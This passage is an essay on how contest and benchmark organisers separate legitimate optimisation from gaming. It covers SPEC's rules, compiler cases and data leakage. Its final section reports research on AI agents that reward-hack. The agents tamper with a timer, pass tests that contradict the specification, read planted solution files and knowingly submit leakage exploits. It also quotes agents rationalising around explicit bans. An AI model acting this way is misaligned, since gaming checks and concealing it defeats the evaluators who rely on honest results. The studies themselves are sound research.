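where E means the average over all applicants. If I(f) is above zero, the rule encourages improvement; otherwise it encourages gaming. A second version of the definition compares the same quantities for applicants who start with a given set of features. An organiser judging one technique needs this narrower kind of comparison, with the quantity in the purpose claim as Y.

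A contest score is normally an effect of quality rather than a cause of it, as a fast time is an effect of a good compiler. Miller and colleagues show that rewarding an effect can still produce improvement if the easiest way to raise it involves raising the cause.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a scoring rule can make honest effort the best strategy. A teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 units of progress on both, while an hour of cheating on the test or copying homework adds 3 units on that piece of work only. The dishonest method is faster for either piece of work alone. But to match an hour of studying on both, a student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in this situation the teacher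 can always weight the two grades so that studying is the student's best choice. If cheating and copying each added 5 units an hour, matching an hour of studying would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting would persuade a student to spend all the time studying.

The same arithmetic supports scoring entries on several different tasks, because a general improvement counts on all of them, while a task-specific trick has to be built again for each. It may also explain why the six programs in SPECint92 gave poor protection against the eqntott optimisation. A few lines of code tripled the speed of one program, and few general improvements could gain as much for so little work. The result assumes that entrants know what each kind of effort achieves. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) sensibly drops this assumption, because an entrant may not know whether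 a trick improves the method or only its score.

Organisers may not know which optimisations are legitimate either. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as discovering which variables cause which. SPEC's founders, for example, all agreed that SPICE, a circuit simulator, was a classic test of floating-point arithmetic, so they did not check the particular run they had chosen. Mashey later admitted that this run was almost entirely integer work. A manufacturer could have raised its SPICE result without improving the floating-point arithmetic that the founders thought they were measuring.

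Watching what happens when entrants chase a score can help distinguish legitimate optimisation from an exploit. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies decision-makers who use people's strategic behaviour to find out which features affect the outcome. For example, if job applicants double their open-source contributions but new recruits are no better at the job, the company has learned that making more contributions does not improve job performance. Organisers can run a similar test by removing a suspicious technique from an entry and comparing both versions on fresh data.

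### Disclosure

A technique passes the disclosure test if everyone who relies on the score would still accept it as support for the purpose claim after reading a complete and accurate account of how the entry earned it. A manufacturer could expect customers to be pleased to learn that its compiler reorganises matrix calculations to use the cache better, but not that it searches for Dongarra's name.

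This hypothetical test differs from asking whether an entrant was open. In February 1996 a newsgroup member mentioned having unofficial SPEC results for Sun's workstations under a non-disclosure agreement. Mashey, who worked for Sun's rival Silicon Graphics, was not sure that this broke any rule but called it "against the spirit of SPEC cooperativeness and openness". He complained that competitors published figures for everyone to attack, while Sun could win orders with figures that nobody could check. Sun's results may have been honest, so the secrecy was a fault in conduct and was not evidence about the technique. Publishing an exploit in full does not make it legitimate either.

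### Five cases

Two further cases come from machine learning. The first is an offline search over random seeds. A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, and in training a neural network it typically fixes the starting values and the order of the examples. Different seeds give slightly different scores, so an entrant can train the same network offline with 10,000 different seeds and submit the one that scores best. The purpose claim here is that the entrant's training method produces better models.

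Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The best of 10,000 runs will then score almost 0.4 points above the average, although the method has not changed. Some of this gain may be real, because certain starting values lead to a better network, and the rest is luck with the particular test questions. If the two contribute equally to the variation, about 0.2 points should remain when the organisers test that network on new data. If they retrain it with a new seed, they should expect none of the gain to remain.

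The second case comes from a 2026 contest to identify aquaculture ponds, on the African competition platform Zindi. A day after it opened, a participant reported in *Critical Data Leakage* (BigZ, 2026) that anyone could get a perfect score without a model. The training file listed 570 examples labelled 0 and then 393 labelled 1, and the test file appeared to keep the same order with the labels removed. BigZ checked this by correlating each feature with the label in the training file and with the row number in the test file. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.911 with each other.

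Part of the contest's score depended only on ranking the 1s above the 0s, so an entrant could submit the row numbers as predictions. For the other part, predicting 0 for the first 515 rows and 1 for the rest was enough. Another participant reproduced the finding and asked the organisers to shuffle the rows and score everyone again.

The table applies the four tests to these two cases and to three of Mashey's.

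| Case | Generality | Information | Causation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General compiler advance (matrix300) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, though readers would discount the size of the gain |
| Benchmark detection ("DONGARRA") | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| eqntott optimisation | Fails as built; a general version would pass | Passes | Fails for most customers | Fails for most customers |
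| Search over random seeds | Fails for the seed; may pass for the search | Disputed | Fails for the training method; may pass for the one network | Fails for the training method |
| Predictions from row order | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Where the tests disagree

Benchmark detection shows most clearly why the information test is not enough. A compiler that recognised LINPACK by finding Dongarra's name in the source used only information it was allowed to use, because LINPACK was public and a compiler has to read the program it translates. Its score was still worthless as evidence of how it would perform on customers' programs.

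Researchers disagree about how the information test applies to the seed search. Kapoor and Narayanan count choosing a model's features by their performance on test data as leakage, and choosing a seed that way looks very similar. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, instead call repeated use of the same test data a bias in evaluation. They argue that no knowledge passes from the test into the training, because the researcher has only made many comparisons and reported the best result. The distinction helps an organiser choose a remedy. Blocking access to the answers stops leakage, while fresh test data or an average over new seeds corrects for a lucky result. The distinction does not excuse the entry, because its score overstates the training method's performance in either case.

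The generality test is hard to apply to seed search, for the reason Click identified. The winning seed is useless on another task, but training many times and keeping the best network could help on almost any task, to the extent that some networks really are better. An entrant might honestly describe the entry either way. The organisers have to decide whether they are comparing training methods or finished networks. If they are comparing methods, the search uses a lot of compute to hide the average result. If they are comparing finished networks, it may be legitimate. To compare methods at equal compute, they also need to count the 10,000 runs.

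The eqntott optimisation can also satisfy causation without satisfying generality. It made eqntott run faster, so the measured quantity improved for anyone who used that program all day, but it helped with nothing else. It fails in the table because SPEC's claim concerned a much wider group of customers.

The problem with matrix300 is the benchmark itself. Blocking was a legitimate advance, but a customer who knew how it worked would not expect other programs to speed up as much, and would no longer treat the result as a test of memory. SPEC was right to retire the benchmark, because rejecting the compiler would have punished good work.

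The result of the disclosure test depends on who reads the explanation. Compiler writers who all target eqntott might not object to a rival who does the same, but a customer would feel cheated, so the reader should be someone who relies on the purpose claim. The test also requires someone who can explain how the system gets its results, and sometimes nobody can. The maker of the X-ray network that detected a hospital's stamp could have described the training procedure truthfully and completely without mentioning the stamp.

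Causation comes closest to what organisers want to know, but it is usually the hardest to establish. The other three tests are easier to apply and provide evidence about causation. An organiser who suspects an entry can list its inputs, run it on altered tasks, and ask the entrant to explain plainly why it works. If the results conflict, the organiser should state in the ruling which claim about the competition's purpose they relied on, because a seed search can be acceptable under one claim and an exploit under another.

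Judging techniques one at a time can still miss the gradual damage done by many adjustments that might each look too minor to reject. Mashey thought a little precise targeting was hard to stop, but that "hordes of benchmarkers" tuning a small set of programs would eventually produce gains unrelated to anything real. Organisers who see many such adjustments need to replace the test, as SPEC did every few years.

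## Writing down a standard that code cannot check

SPEC last replaced its processor benchmarks in May 2026. The new suites, SPEC CPU 2026 (SPEC, 2026), contain 52 benchmarks taken from real applications, such as a Python interpreter and a chess engine. Manufacturers still compile the programs themselves, so they can still tune their compilers to the benchmarks. SPEC also rewrote its rule about when such tuning goes too far, and the new rule is one of the most detailed spirit clauses any organiser has published.

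### The ban on benchmark specials

Rule 1.4.2 of SPEC's CPU 2026 run rules forbids benchmark specials. The rule defines a benchmark special as a "performance method" fitted so artificially or narrowly to one of SPEC's benchmarks that it does not "reasonably apply" to real-world code from independent authors. Real-world code means widely used, production-quality software. The definition also covers "magic numbers", constants that a compiler writer picks because they happen to suit the benchmark.

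For compilers, a performance method is a single optimisation with the minimum it needs to work on its own, including its checks on whether it is safe and worth using. This definition answers much of Cliff Click's objection about eqntott. A manufacturer cannot defend a narrow recogniser by calling it vectorisation, because the committee judges the specific optimisation and not the family it belongs to. The manufacturer also cannot defend the recogniser by bundling it with useful optimisations and measuring them together.

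No program can decide what "reasonably" means, so the rule lists the evidence that counts. Test A can condemn a method. The method is a benchmark special if somebody demonstrates any of these:

- It looks for information specific to SPEC, such as a benchmark's name or file path.
- The compiler contains parts of a benchmark's source code, input or output.
- It depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation.

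The notes to test A exempt "flag mining", which means trying many combinations of compiler settings and keeping the best. Flag mining resembles a search over random seeds, and people could argue about it for a long time, but SPEC says it is allowed.

Test B clears a method if someone shows that it takes effect on at least one piece of independently written, real-world code and makes that code more than 1.75% faster. The speedup is measured by comparing the median of ten runs with the method on to the median of ten with it off.

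If only one of the two tests succeeds, it settles the matter. If both succeed or both fail, the committee turns to two lists of indicators, C and D, which are labelled subjective in the rules. C indicators count against a method, such as preconditions too specific to occur in a real program. D indicators count in its favour, and include a benefit to significantly different pieces of code, even within SPEC's own suites, and acceptance into a community compiler. A gain above 1.75% on a program written specially for the investigation also counts in its favour, but less than a gain on real software.

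To guard this evidence, SPEC must be able to review the source code, build scripts and inputs of any program used in the tests. Under C and D, nobody may design or alter a real-world program to resemble a benchmark. The committee also reserves the right to review cases where the definition and the tests seem to disagree.

### One optimisation, four versions

Suppose a SPEC benchmark spends much of its time checking whether two file paths are identical. Compilers usually generate code that compares strings from the beginning, but paths in the same folder all begin the same way. A manufacturer's compiler generates code that compares the last eight bytes first and reads the rest only if those match. This cuts the benchmark's run time from 200 seconds to 170, making it about 18% faster.

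The manufacturer then tries a popular backup program whose authors have no connection with SPEC:

| Optimisation | Ten run times in seconds, sorted | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 40.0, 40.1, 40.2, 40.2, 40.3, 40.3, 40.4, 40.5, 40.6, 40.9 | 40.30 |
| On | 39.2, 39.3, 39.4, 39.4, 39.4, 39.5, 39.5, 39.6, 39.7, 39.9 | 39.45 |

The speed gain is 40.30 / 39.45 − 1, or about 2.2%, so test B succeeds. Test A fails, because the compiler does not look for the benchmark or store any of it, and its developers could have learned from any computer that file paths share a beginning. The optimisation is therefore legitimate, even though it helps the benchmark eight times as much as it helps the backup program.

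Small changes to the facts lead to different results:

| Version | Test A | Test B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Not shown | Shown | Allowed |
| Compiler stores the benchmark's own list of paths, and helps nothing else | Shown | Not shown | Benchmark special |
| Optimisation works generally, but the compiler also forces it on when it sees the benchmark's name | Shown | Shown | C and D decide |
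| As described, but the backup program gains only 1% | Not shown | Not shown | C and D decide |

The third version is the most awkward because a compiler that recognises a benchmark by name could still be judged acceptable. The committee could prevent this by treating the name check as a separate method, since the optimisation works without it. Test A would then rule out the name check, and the general optimisation could stay.

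The fourth version should probably be allowed. Many programs compare strings with long shared beginnings, so the optimisation is not specific to the benchmark. If it worked only on strings of exactly 47 bytes, the indicators under C would count heavily against it. SPEC gives no formula for weighing C against D, so two careful committees could reach different conclusions about a version between these two.

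Test B is lenient, because a manufacturer needs only one favourable program and may choose it. Some programs will also pass by luck. If run times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, an optimisation with no effect would clear the threshold on roughly one program in 2,000. With a standard deviation of 2%, it would do so on about one in 20. Someone prepared to test hundreds of programs could find a lucky one, so the committee would be wise to repeat the measurement on the chosen program.

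### Which rule wins

SPEC's ban on benchmark specials is part of rule 1, a statement of philosophy that comes before the detailed rules on compiling, running and reporting. Under rule 1.9, the detailed rules normally take priority if the two conflict. The philosophy governs when the detailed rules contradict each other, when they are unclear or silent, and when changes in technology or in SPEC's own policy have made them obsolete.

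Rule 2.2.2, for example, generally forbids replacing a benchmark's routines with ready-made ones based on the routine's name. It makes an exception for certain standard linear-algebra routines in "peak" results, for which a manufacturer may tune each benchmark separately. A rival might object that any substitution by name is unfair, but the objection should fail because the exception is specific. If a manufacturer invents a kind of substitution that the detailed rules do not mention, the philosophy applies.

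This order gives entrants much of the security that formalists want, because they can rely on a specific permission. They still cannot assume that something is allowed just because the rules don't mention it. The word "normally" allows an exception for cases like Fuller's military truck, where a rule is clear but applying it would be absurd. SPEC does not define when that exception applies, and an organiser with less of a reputation to protect might use it too often.

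Under Rule 1.9, people with a question should first try to answer it from the detailed rules, then from the philosophy, and they should notify the committee. SPEC may then issue a ruling and may amend the rules so that the question doesn't come up again.

### From the 1995 wording to the Intel ruling

SPEC's earlier rules were much vaguer. For its CPU95 suites, SPEC (1994, revised September 1995) conceded that it was "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between legitimate optimisations that happened to help its benchmarks and those that specifically targeted them. Its conventions required that an optimisation produce correct code and improve performance for a class of programs larger than a SPEC benchmark or suite, and that the manufacturer support it and encourage its general use. If an optimisation seemed to break these conventions, SPEC could investigate and ask the manufacturer to withdraw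 it or make it more general.

Those conventions lasted a long time. The CPU 2017 rules, in the version SPEC (2020) published, still included the remark about the exact line. They added that a tester must be able to make "a credible public claim" that a class of real applications may benefit. But a manufacturer and a critic could honestly disagree about how large the class had to be and how much it had to benefit.

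SPEC applied this wording to a compiler from Intel, which many server makers used for their official results. The disputed benchmark, 523.xalancbmk, converts XML documents into other formats such as HTML. In a note attached to a result from the server maker xFusion, SPEC (2023) ruled that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a transformation with "narrow applicability". The ruling also covered 623.xalancbmk, the same program's version in another suite. SPEC would publish no more results that used the transformation, but it left the existing ones in its database "for historical reference".

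xFusion's result first appeared in April 2023, and the annotated copy dates from 29 January 2024. The press noticed in February. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave the first count, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* put the number above 2,600. "Invalidates" is too strong. SPEC annotated the results and did not remove them or recalculate their scores.

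According to TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results*, the technology site Phoronix estimated that the optimisation could raise the overall integer score by 9% in the speed suite and about 4% in the rate suite, which runs many copies of each program at once. Each score is the geometric mean of ten benchmarks, so if one benchmark produced the whole gain, it would have had to run about 2.4 times as fast in the speed suite (1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4) and about 1.5 times as fast in the rate suite (1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.5). xFusion's machine had an overall rate score of 282, and if the 4% estimate held for it, it would have scored about 271 without the optimisation.

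ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* gives similar evidence. It compared a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server, tested with the old compiler, with a Dell server that had a slightly faster Intel processor and a newer compiler without the optimisation. The Dell was faster on nine of the ten benchmarks but markedly slower on the tenth, 523.xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways, so the result is only suggestive. Testing whether the optimisation caused the difference would require running the same machine with it on and off.

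Intel told TechRadar that it respected the committee's decision. SPEC's remedy seems fair, because Intel wrote the compiler and companies like xFusion only used it, so deleting their results would have punished them for Intel's choice. The note is less satisfactory as a precedent, because it does not describe the transformation or name any other program on which SPEC tried it. A compiler writer can learn from it that SPEC rejected a narrow transformation, but not how narrow it was.

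### What the 2026 text changed

The 2026 rules replace the remark about the exact line with tests. Under the old rules, a published result was an implicit claim that its methods were mature and general. Under the new rules, a compliant result "shall not include benchmark specials", and a manufacturer accused of using one can answer with a measurement instead of a credible claim.

The accusation against the Intel compiler would now be more definite. Prior knowledge of SPEC's code and data is very close to the third item in test A. Intel could have replied by finding one independent program that ran more than 1.75% faster, and the committee would then have had to go on to C and D. A ServeTheHome reader suggested that other document converters might contain code similar to the benchmark's, and test B would check that kind of guess by experiment.

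The Intel case probably had some influence on the new wording, but this is an inference from the resemblance between the ruling and test A. Neither SPEC nor Intel seems to have said publicly that the case led to the change. SPEC's launch announcement does not mention the ruling, and its overview of the new suites states only that "various rules were updated". In *SPEC CPU 2026 Benchmark Suites*, the committee's chair, Silber-Chaussumier, describes how competing companies, including Intel, wrote the suites together, but does not mention the ruling either. The committee had been working on the update since 2020.

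The size of a gain does not show whether the optimisation behind it complies with the new rule. In the week of the launch, ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared two versions of LLVM, an open-source compiler. One benchmark, which runs queries on encrypted data, ran 63% faster with the newer version on an Intel machine, 90% faster on an AMD machine and 129% faster on an Nvidia machine. ServeTheHome could not tell which of dozens of changes was responsible. Gains this large are a good reason to investigate, but nobody can apply the tests until they have isolated the optimisation that caused them. That optimisation may well be a general improvement, like the one that ruined matrix300.

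### What other clauses let an organiser do

OpenAI's Parameter Golf took a much looser approach. Entrants had to train a small language model in ten minutes on eight specified processors, and the model and its code had to fit into 16 million bytes. The organisers worried about "external compute", meaning computation that an entrant does before the official run and carries into it. They acknowledged in their FAQ that there was "no perfectly clean line" and reserved the right to disqualify runs outside the spirit of the challenge. Entrants could tune the settings of a standard training method over several runs, try different network designs and analyse training curves, but they could not brute-force random seeds to sneak in extra compute.

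This clause lets organisers reject almost anything with little proof. It is quick to write and covers techniques that nobody has thought of. But the permitted practices are very different from the forbidden one, and an automated search over a thousand combinations of settings falls somewhere between them. The organisers also encouraged aggressive, creative methods of evaluation. Without an order of priority like SPEC's, an entrant with an aggressive method could not tell whether the encouragement or the spirit clause would prevail. The FAQ did at least promise that entrants would not be penalised for asking first.

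Parameter Golf also had a hard rule that served some of the same purpose. A new record had to beat the old one by a set margin, and the entrant had to supply enough training runs to show that the improvement was very unlikely to be luck. This makes a single lucky seed much less useful, whether or not anybody can prove that the entrant searched for it. Organisers need the spirit clause less when a rule can remove the reward for a technique.

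The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which sets benchmarks for database systems, also bans benchmark specials. Its specifications list questions for judging a suspicious feature, such as whether the vendor documents and supports it, whether restrictions make it useless outside the benchmark, and whether customers use it. No single answer decides the case. The judges consider whether the evidence as a whole clearly points to a benchmark special, but they do not need to be certain.

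The TPC's approach lets an organiser act on circumstantial evidence. A feature that no customer uses and its own vendor discourages could fail even if somebody found one real program that it sped up. Under SPEC's rules, that one program would clear the feature unless test A also succeeded. SPEC's version is more predictable but easier to defeat with a carefully chosen demonstration. Organisers who cannot run experiments on a suspicious entry will usually need an approach like the TPC's.

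MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the speed of machine-learning systems, has a narrower rule that a system may not detect that it is running a benchmark and behave differently. Organisers who find the detection code do not have to show that the optimisation is useless elsewhere, so the third version of the file-path compiler would fail at once. But the rule misses a system fitted so closely to the benchmark that it does not need to detect it. The eqntott optimisation might have passed, depending on whether recognising a few lines of code counts as detecting a benchmark.

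AlgoPerf, a contest for methods that train neural networks faster, relies more on examples. The organisers state in the rules that they want methods that work on many tasks without customisation, and they reserve the right to disqualify a submission that sidesteps this purpose without breaking a specific rule. They then list what submissions may and may not do. For instance, an entrant may choose one value of a training setting that works well across all the tasks, but may not calculate the best value for each task in advance and have the program look it up. Both approaches involve work done beforehand, but only the second produces results specific to a task. Entrants learn more from a pair of similar cases like this than from examples at opposite extremes.

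Some restrictions concern conduct that an organiser cannot see, such as how many experiments an entrant ran at home. An honour-system clause forbids the conduct anyway and relies on entrants to comply. SPEC depends partly on honour, since its rules assume an honest tester and it employs no independent auditor. Such a clause gives organisers grounds to act if evidence turns up later, but until then it restrains only those who choose to comply. It suits contests where cheating would gain little or where competitors would lose a reputation they value.

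### A drafting procedure

According to SPEC's overview, a common mistake is to leave the rules for running a benchmark unwritten because the right way seems obvious, when "a change that seems innocent to one person may surprise another." Following the steps below in order should help an organiser avoid this mistake. The sample wording is for the sorting contest in which every test list was already nearly in order.

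1. Write the purpose claim as a statement that could turn out to be false. "We want innovative sorting programs" gives a judge nothing to test. "The winning program sorts lists of numbers quickly, including lists from sources its author has never seen" tells a judge what to try. If the organisers cannot agree on this sentence, they will not agree on disputed entries either.

2. Write hard rules for whatever affects every entry and a program can check, such as deadlines, sizes, running time and hardware. Exact units matter. Parameter Golf's limit was 16,000,000 bytes and not 16 mebibytes, which would have allowed another 777,216. Where possible, remove the reward for an exploit, for example by generating new test lists after the deadline.

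3. Write the standard in one or two sentences, refer to the purpose claim, and name the evidence that will decide a case. For example: "We may reject a program whose speed depends on features of our test lists that other lists would not share. We will run it on lists from five other sources of our choice, including shuffled lists. We will not reject it under this clause if it takes no more than 10% longer than merge sort on any of them."

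The organisers choose the lists here because copying SPEC's test B would be a mistake. One good example is reasonable evidence for a compiler optimisation, because speeding up a few real programs without affecting the rest still makes the compiler slightly better. But insertion sort would pass a similar test on a bank's transaction log and still take minutes on a shuffled list. The evidence for accepting an entry has to be as broad as the purpose claim.

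4. Add worked examples in pairs that differ by one important fact, and give the reason for each answer. In the sorting contest, a program that uses insertion sort throughout is not allowed. A program that starts with insertion sort but switches to merge sort after 1.5 million comparisons is allowed. It finishes a nearly sorted list before reaching that limit, and on a shuffled list it makes about 20.5 million comparisons where merge sort alone makes 19 million, an increase of 8%. The organisers should state that the examples do not cover everything. Before publishing them, they could ask a few colleagues to judge some invented entries separately, and rewrite the standard wherever the answers differ.

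5. State the order of priority. SPEC's order is a good default: a specific rule wins where it clearly applies, and the purpose claim settles conflicts, ambiguities and gaps. Entrants also need to know that silence is not permission, and whether an FAQ or a message in a chat channel counts as a rule. SPEC requires testers to follow the version of the rules posted on the date of their test, which tells everybody which text applies.

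6. Name the people who will rule. SPEC's committee consists largely of volunteers from competing companies. They have the expertise to understand a rival's compiler and a strong motive to look for faults in it, but the same motive could bias a ruling. A smaller contest could appoint three people, exclude anyone with an entry in the running, and let the entrant reply before they decide. They should publish what the technique did, which evidence they relied on and which part of the standard it failed.

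7. Give entrants a way to ask in advance. SPEC does this for "portability flags", which are settings that a benchmark needs in order to run on a particular machine. A tester who wants a new one must justify it, and the committee considers precedent, effect on performance and several other factors in a published order. A contest should promise an answer within a fixed number of days. It also has to decide when to publish the answer, because immediate publication may give away a good idea, while a private answer gives one entrant an advantage. A reasonable compromise is to publish at once any answer that changes what everyone may do, and to delay the details of a new technique until its author submits it.

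An answer to an entrant's question should bind the organisers only for the technique the entrant described. Under such a clause, Mike Goldman's yes to Patrick Craig would have allowed Craig to send several compressed files but not to hide information in their lengths.

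## Telling AI agents what is allowed, and whether they comply

An entrant who uses a coding agent has to pass the contest's rules on to it, usually in a prompt or a text file that the agent reads before it starts. The agent may still break a rule, either because it doesn't understand that a technique is off limits or because it understands and uses the technique anyway. Organisers need to know which is happening, because clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding but may do little about a knowing violation.

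Researchers call this conduct "reward hacking" or "specification gaming". They usually study it by giving agents a task with a known exploit, varying the instructions, and counting how often the agents use it.

### METR's prompts

In June 2025 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that leading models were exploiting the scorers of its programming and research tasks. In one case a model tampered with the clock that timed its work. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results:

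| Instruction added | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The appeal to the designer's intentions is very close to a spirit clause, and it had the highest exploit rate, though that may be chance. Every figure is a multiple of five, which would fit 20 attempts per prompt, and with samples that small, a gap between 80% and 95% would occur by chance about a third of the time. But none of the four instructions came close to stopping the exploits.

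*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested five models on four scenarios, one adapted from METR's tasks. OpenAI's o3 used exploits by far the most, often despite instructions in the prompt not to.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses tasks that leave little room to argue about whether an agent's method was an exploit. It takes 103 programming puzzles and 349 repairs to real software from two established benchmarks, and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require 5 from a function that should return 4. An agent can pass such a test only by departing from the specification.

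They tested eight models and allowed several submissions per task, with feedback on failed tests. Even with a strict prompt, GPT-5 passed 54% of the software repair tasks in which one test contradicted another and 76% of those in which a single test was wrong.

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the puzzles. All four forbade changing the tests. The loosest told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, and the next loosest left out the instruction to pass them. GPT-5 and o3 each exploited more than 85% of the puzzles under both of these prompts. The strictest told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape their code to pass it. Under that prompt, GPT-5 exploited 1% of the puzzles and o3 exploited 33%.

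The loosest prompt is a poor test of obedience, because an agent cannot both follow the specification and pass a test that contradicts it. The strictest prompt told the agent which instruction took priority, much as SPEC's rules do for manufacturers. GPT-5's main problem seems to have been that it lacked this information. But the strict wording made much less difference on the software repairs, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

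Some of those violations may also have been misunderstandings. In one repair, Claude Opus 4.1 claimed that code contradicting the specification was necessary for compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misread the task.

### Five levels of warning

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested newer agents in August 2026. They used 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer, and left a folder containing the reference solution and the tests where the agent could find it. Monitoring software recorded any access to those files. Five agents attempted every task under five different instructions, and opened the files at these rates:

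| Agent | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Do not open solution or test files | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

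The rates without a warning are hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as telling agents to stay out, but the note only explains what the folder contains, so an agent that opened the files had not disobeyed an instruction. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, which is about as much as an entrant could expect from an agent that had been given no rule.

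The instruction to avoid unintended solutions works like a spirit clause because it names no particular exploit. It cut the rate roughly in half for four of the five agents. Mentioning leaked information lowered the rate for those four to below 6%, and naming the forbidden files lowered it further. These drops suggest that the agents more likely misunderstood the general instruction than knowingly violated it, although an agent that understood it might also be more likely to obey an explicit ban.

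Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate, by contrast, was higher with the vague warning than with none. In one run it reasoned that copying the reference solution "constitutes valid problem-solving, not circumvention". GLM-5.2 was banned from reading the folder's contents. In one run, after executing the files, it reasoned that the ban covered reading them but perhaps not running them.

Under the vague warning, half of the agents that opened the folder did so within the first quarter of the run, so it was not only a last resort. The monitoring covered only the planted files, so agents may have used other exploits that nobody counted.

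Anthropic has published similar comparisons in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it issued with the model. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives the rates at which models used exploits on impossible tasks, with and without an instruction not to. On programming problems, the instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 37.5% to 20.0%, and that of the older Claude Opus 4.6 from 45.0% to 37.5%. On tasks that required operating a graphical interface, Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0% to 31.6%.

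The older problem persists in newer models. Roth and colleagues ran four of their five agents on ImpossibleBench, and all four exploited between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. They do not report which prompt they used, so a loose one may account for part of this. GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate of the four on ImpossibleBench but the highest on the planted folder. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier study using 21 text games, also found that a model's rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. An organiser therefore cannot assume that an agent that behaved well on a benchmark will behave well in a contest.

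### Agents that recognise an exploit and use it

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment most like a machine-learning contest, and its result is the least encouraging. The researchers gave seven agents training data, a public test set and a scorer, and told them to get the best score they could. In one task, rows from the same source, such as one person or device, appeared in both the training and test data. In another, the training data contained near-copies of the test rows. An agent could make honest predictions in both tasks, but looking up the matching rows scored better. A third task had no pattern to learn, so an agent could only score reliably above chance by fitting the public answers. The researchers then checked each submission on hidden data without the shortcut.

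In half of the 1,258 runs, the prompt contained nearly everything a good spirit clause should. It told agents to improve performance on the underlying task, listed leakage, duplication and overlapping sources among the things that would not count as success, and required agents to discard and report any result that seemed to depend on them. The exploit rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%, though the increase could be due to chance.

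The 60.2% figure overstates the misconduct. Without a statement of purpose, an agent could not know that the hidden data would come only from new sources, and it is ordinary practice to predict a returning customer's behaviour from their history. The 54.0% figure is harder to excuse because the prompt had listed those shortcuts as invalid.

The agents' explanations suggest that they committed many of these violations knowingly. Two AI judges agreed that 681 runs ended in an exploit, and in 59% of those the agent had identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 matched pairs of runs in which the same agent used an exploit under both prompts. When the prompt stated the purpose, the share of agents that called their method invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, but those agents still submitted it. Asking agents to label every experiment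 valid or invalid as they worked made no difference either.

However, the instructions were not entirely consistent. They also described the goal as simply getting the best score and told agents never to stop trying for a better one. Agents facing this conflict might have done better with an explicit order of priority, as GPT-5 did on the ImpossibleBench puzzles.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that models broke clear rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reported cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. AISI ran 475 cybersecurity tests on each of five models, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each task had clear rules and a defined route to the solution, and that GPT-5.4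 cheated at a rate of 14.1%.

AISI also asked the models afterwards about what they had done. The models said their conduct was wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These answers are weak evidence of what a model understood at the time, because it may see the problem only when asked, or may defend conduct it had earlier recognised as forbidden.

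Training may partly explain why models knowingly break rules. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. The later model in each pair used exploits 32% to 170% more often. A model that was rewarded for using exploits in training may keep looking for them even when a contest's rules forbid them.

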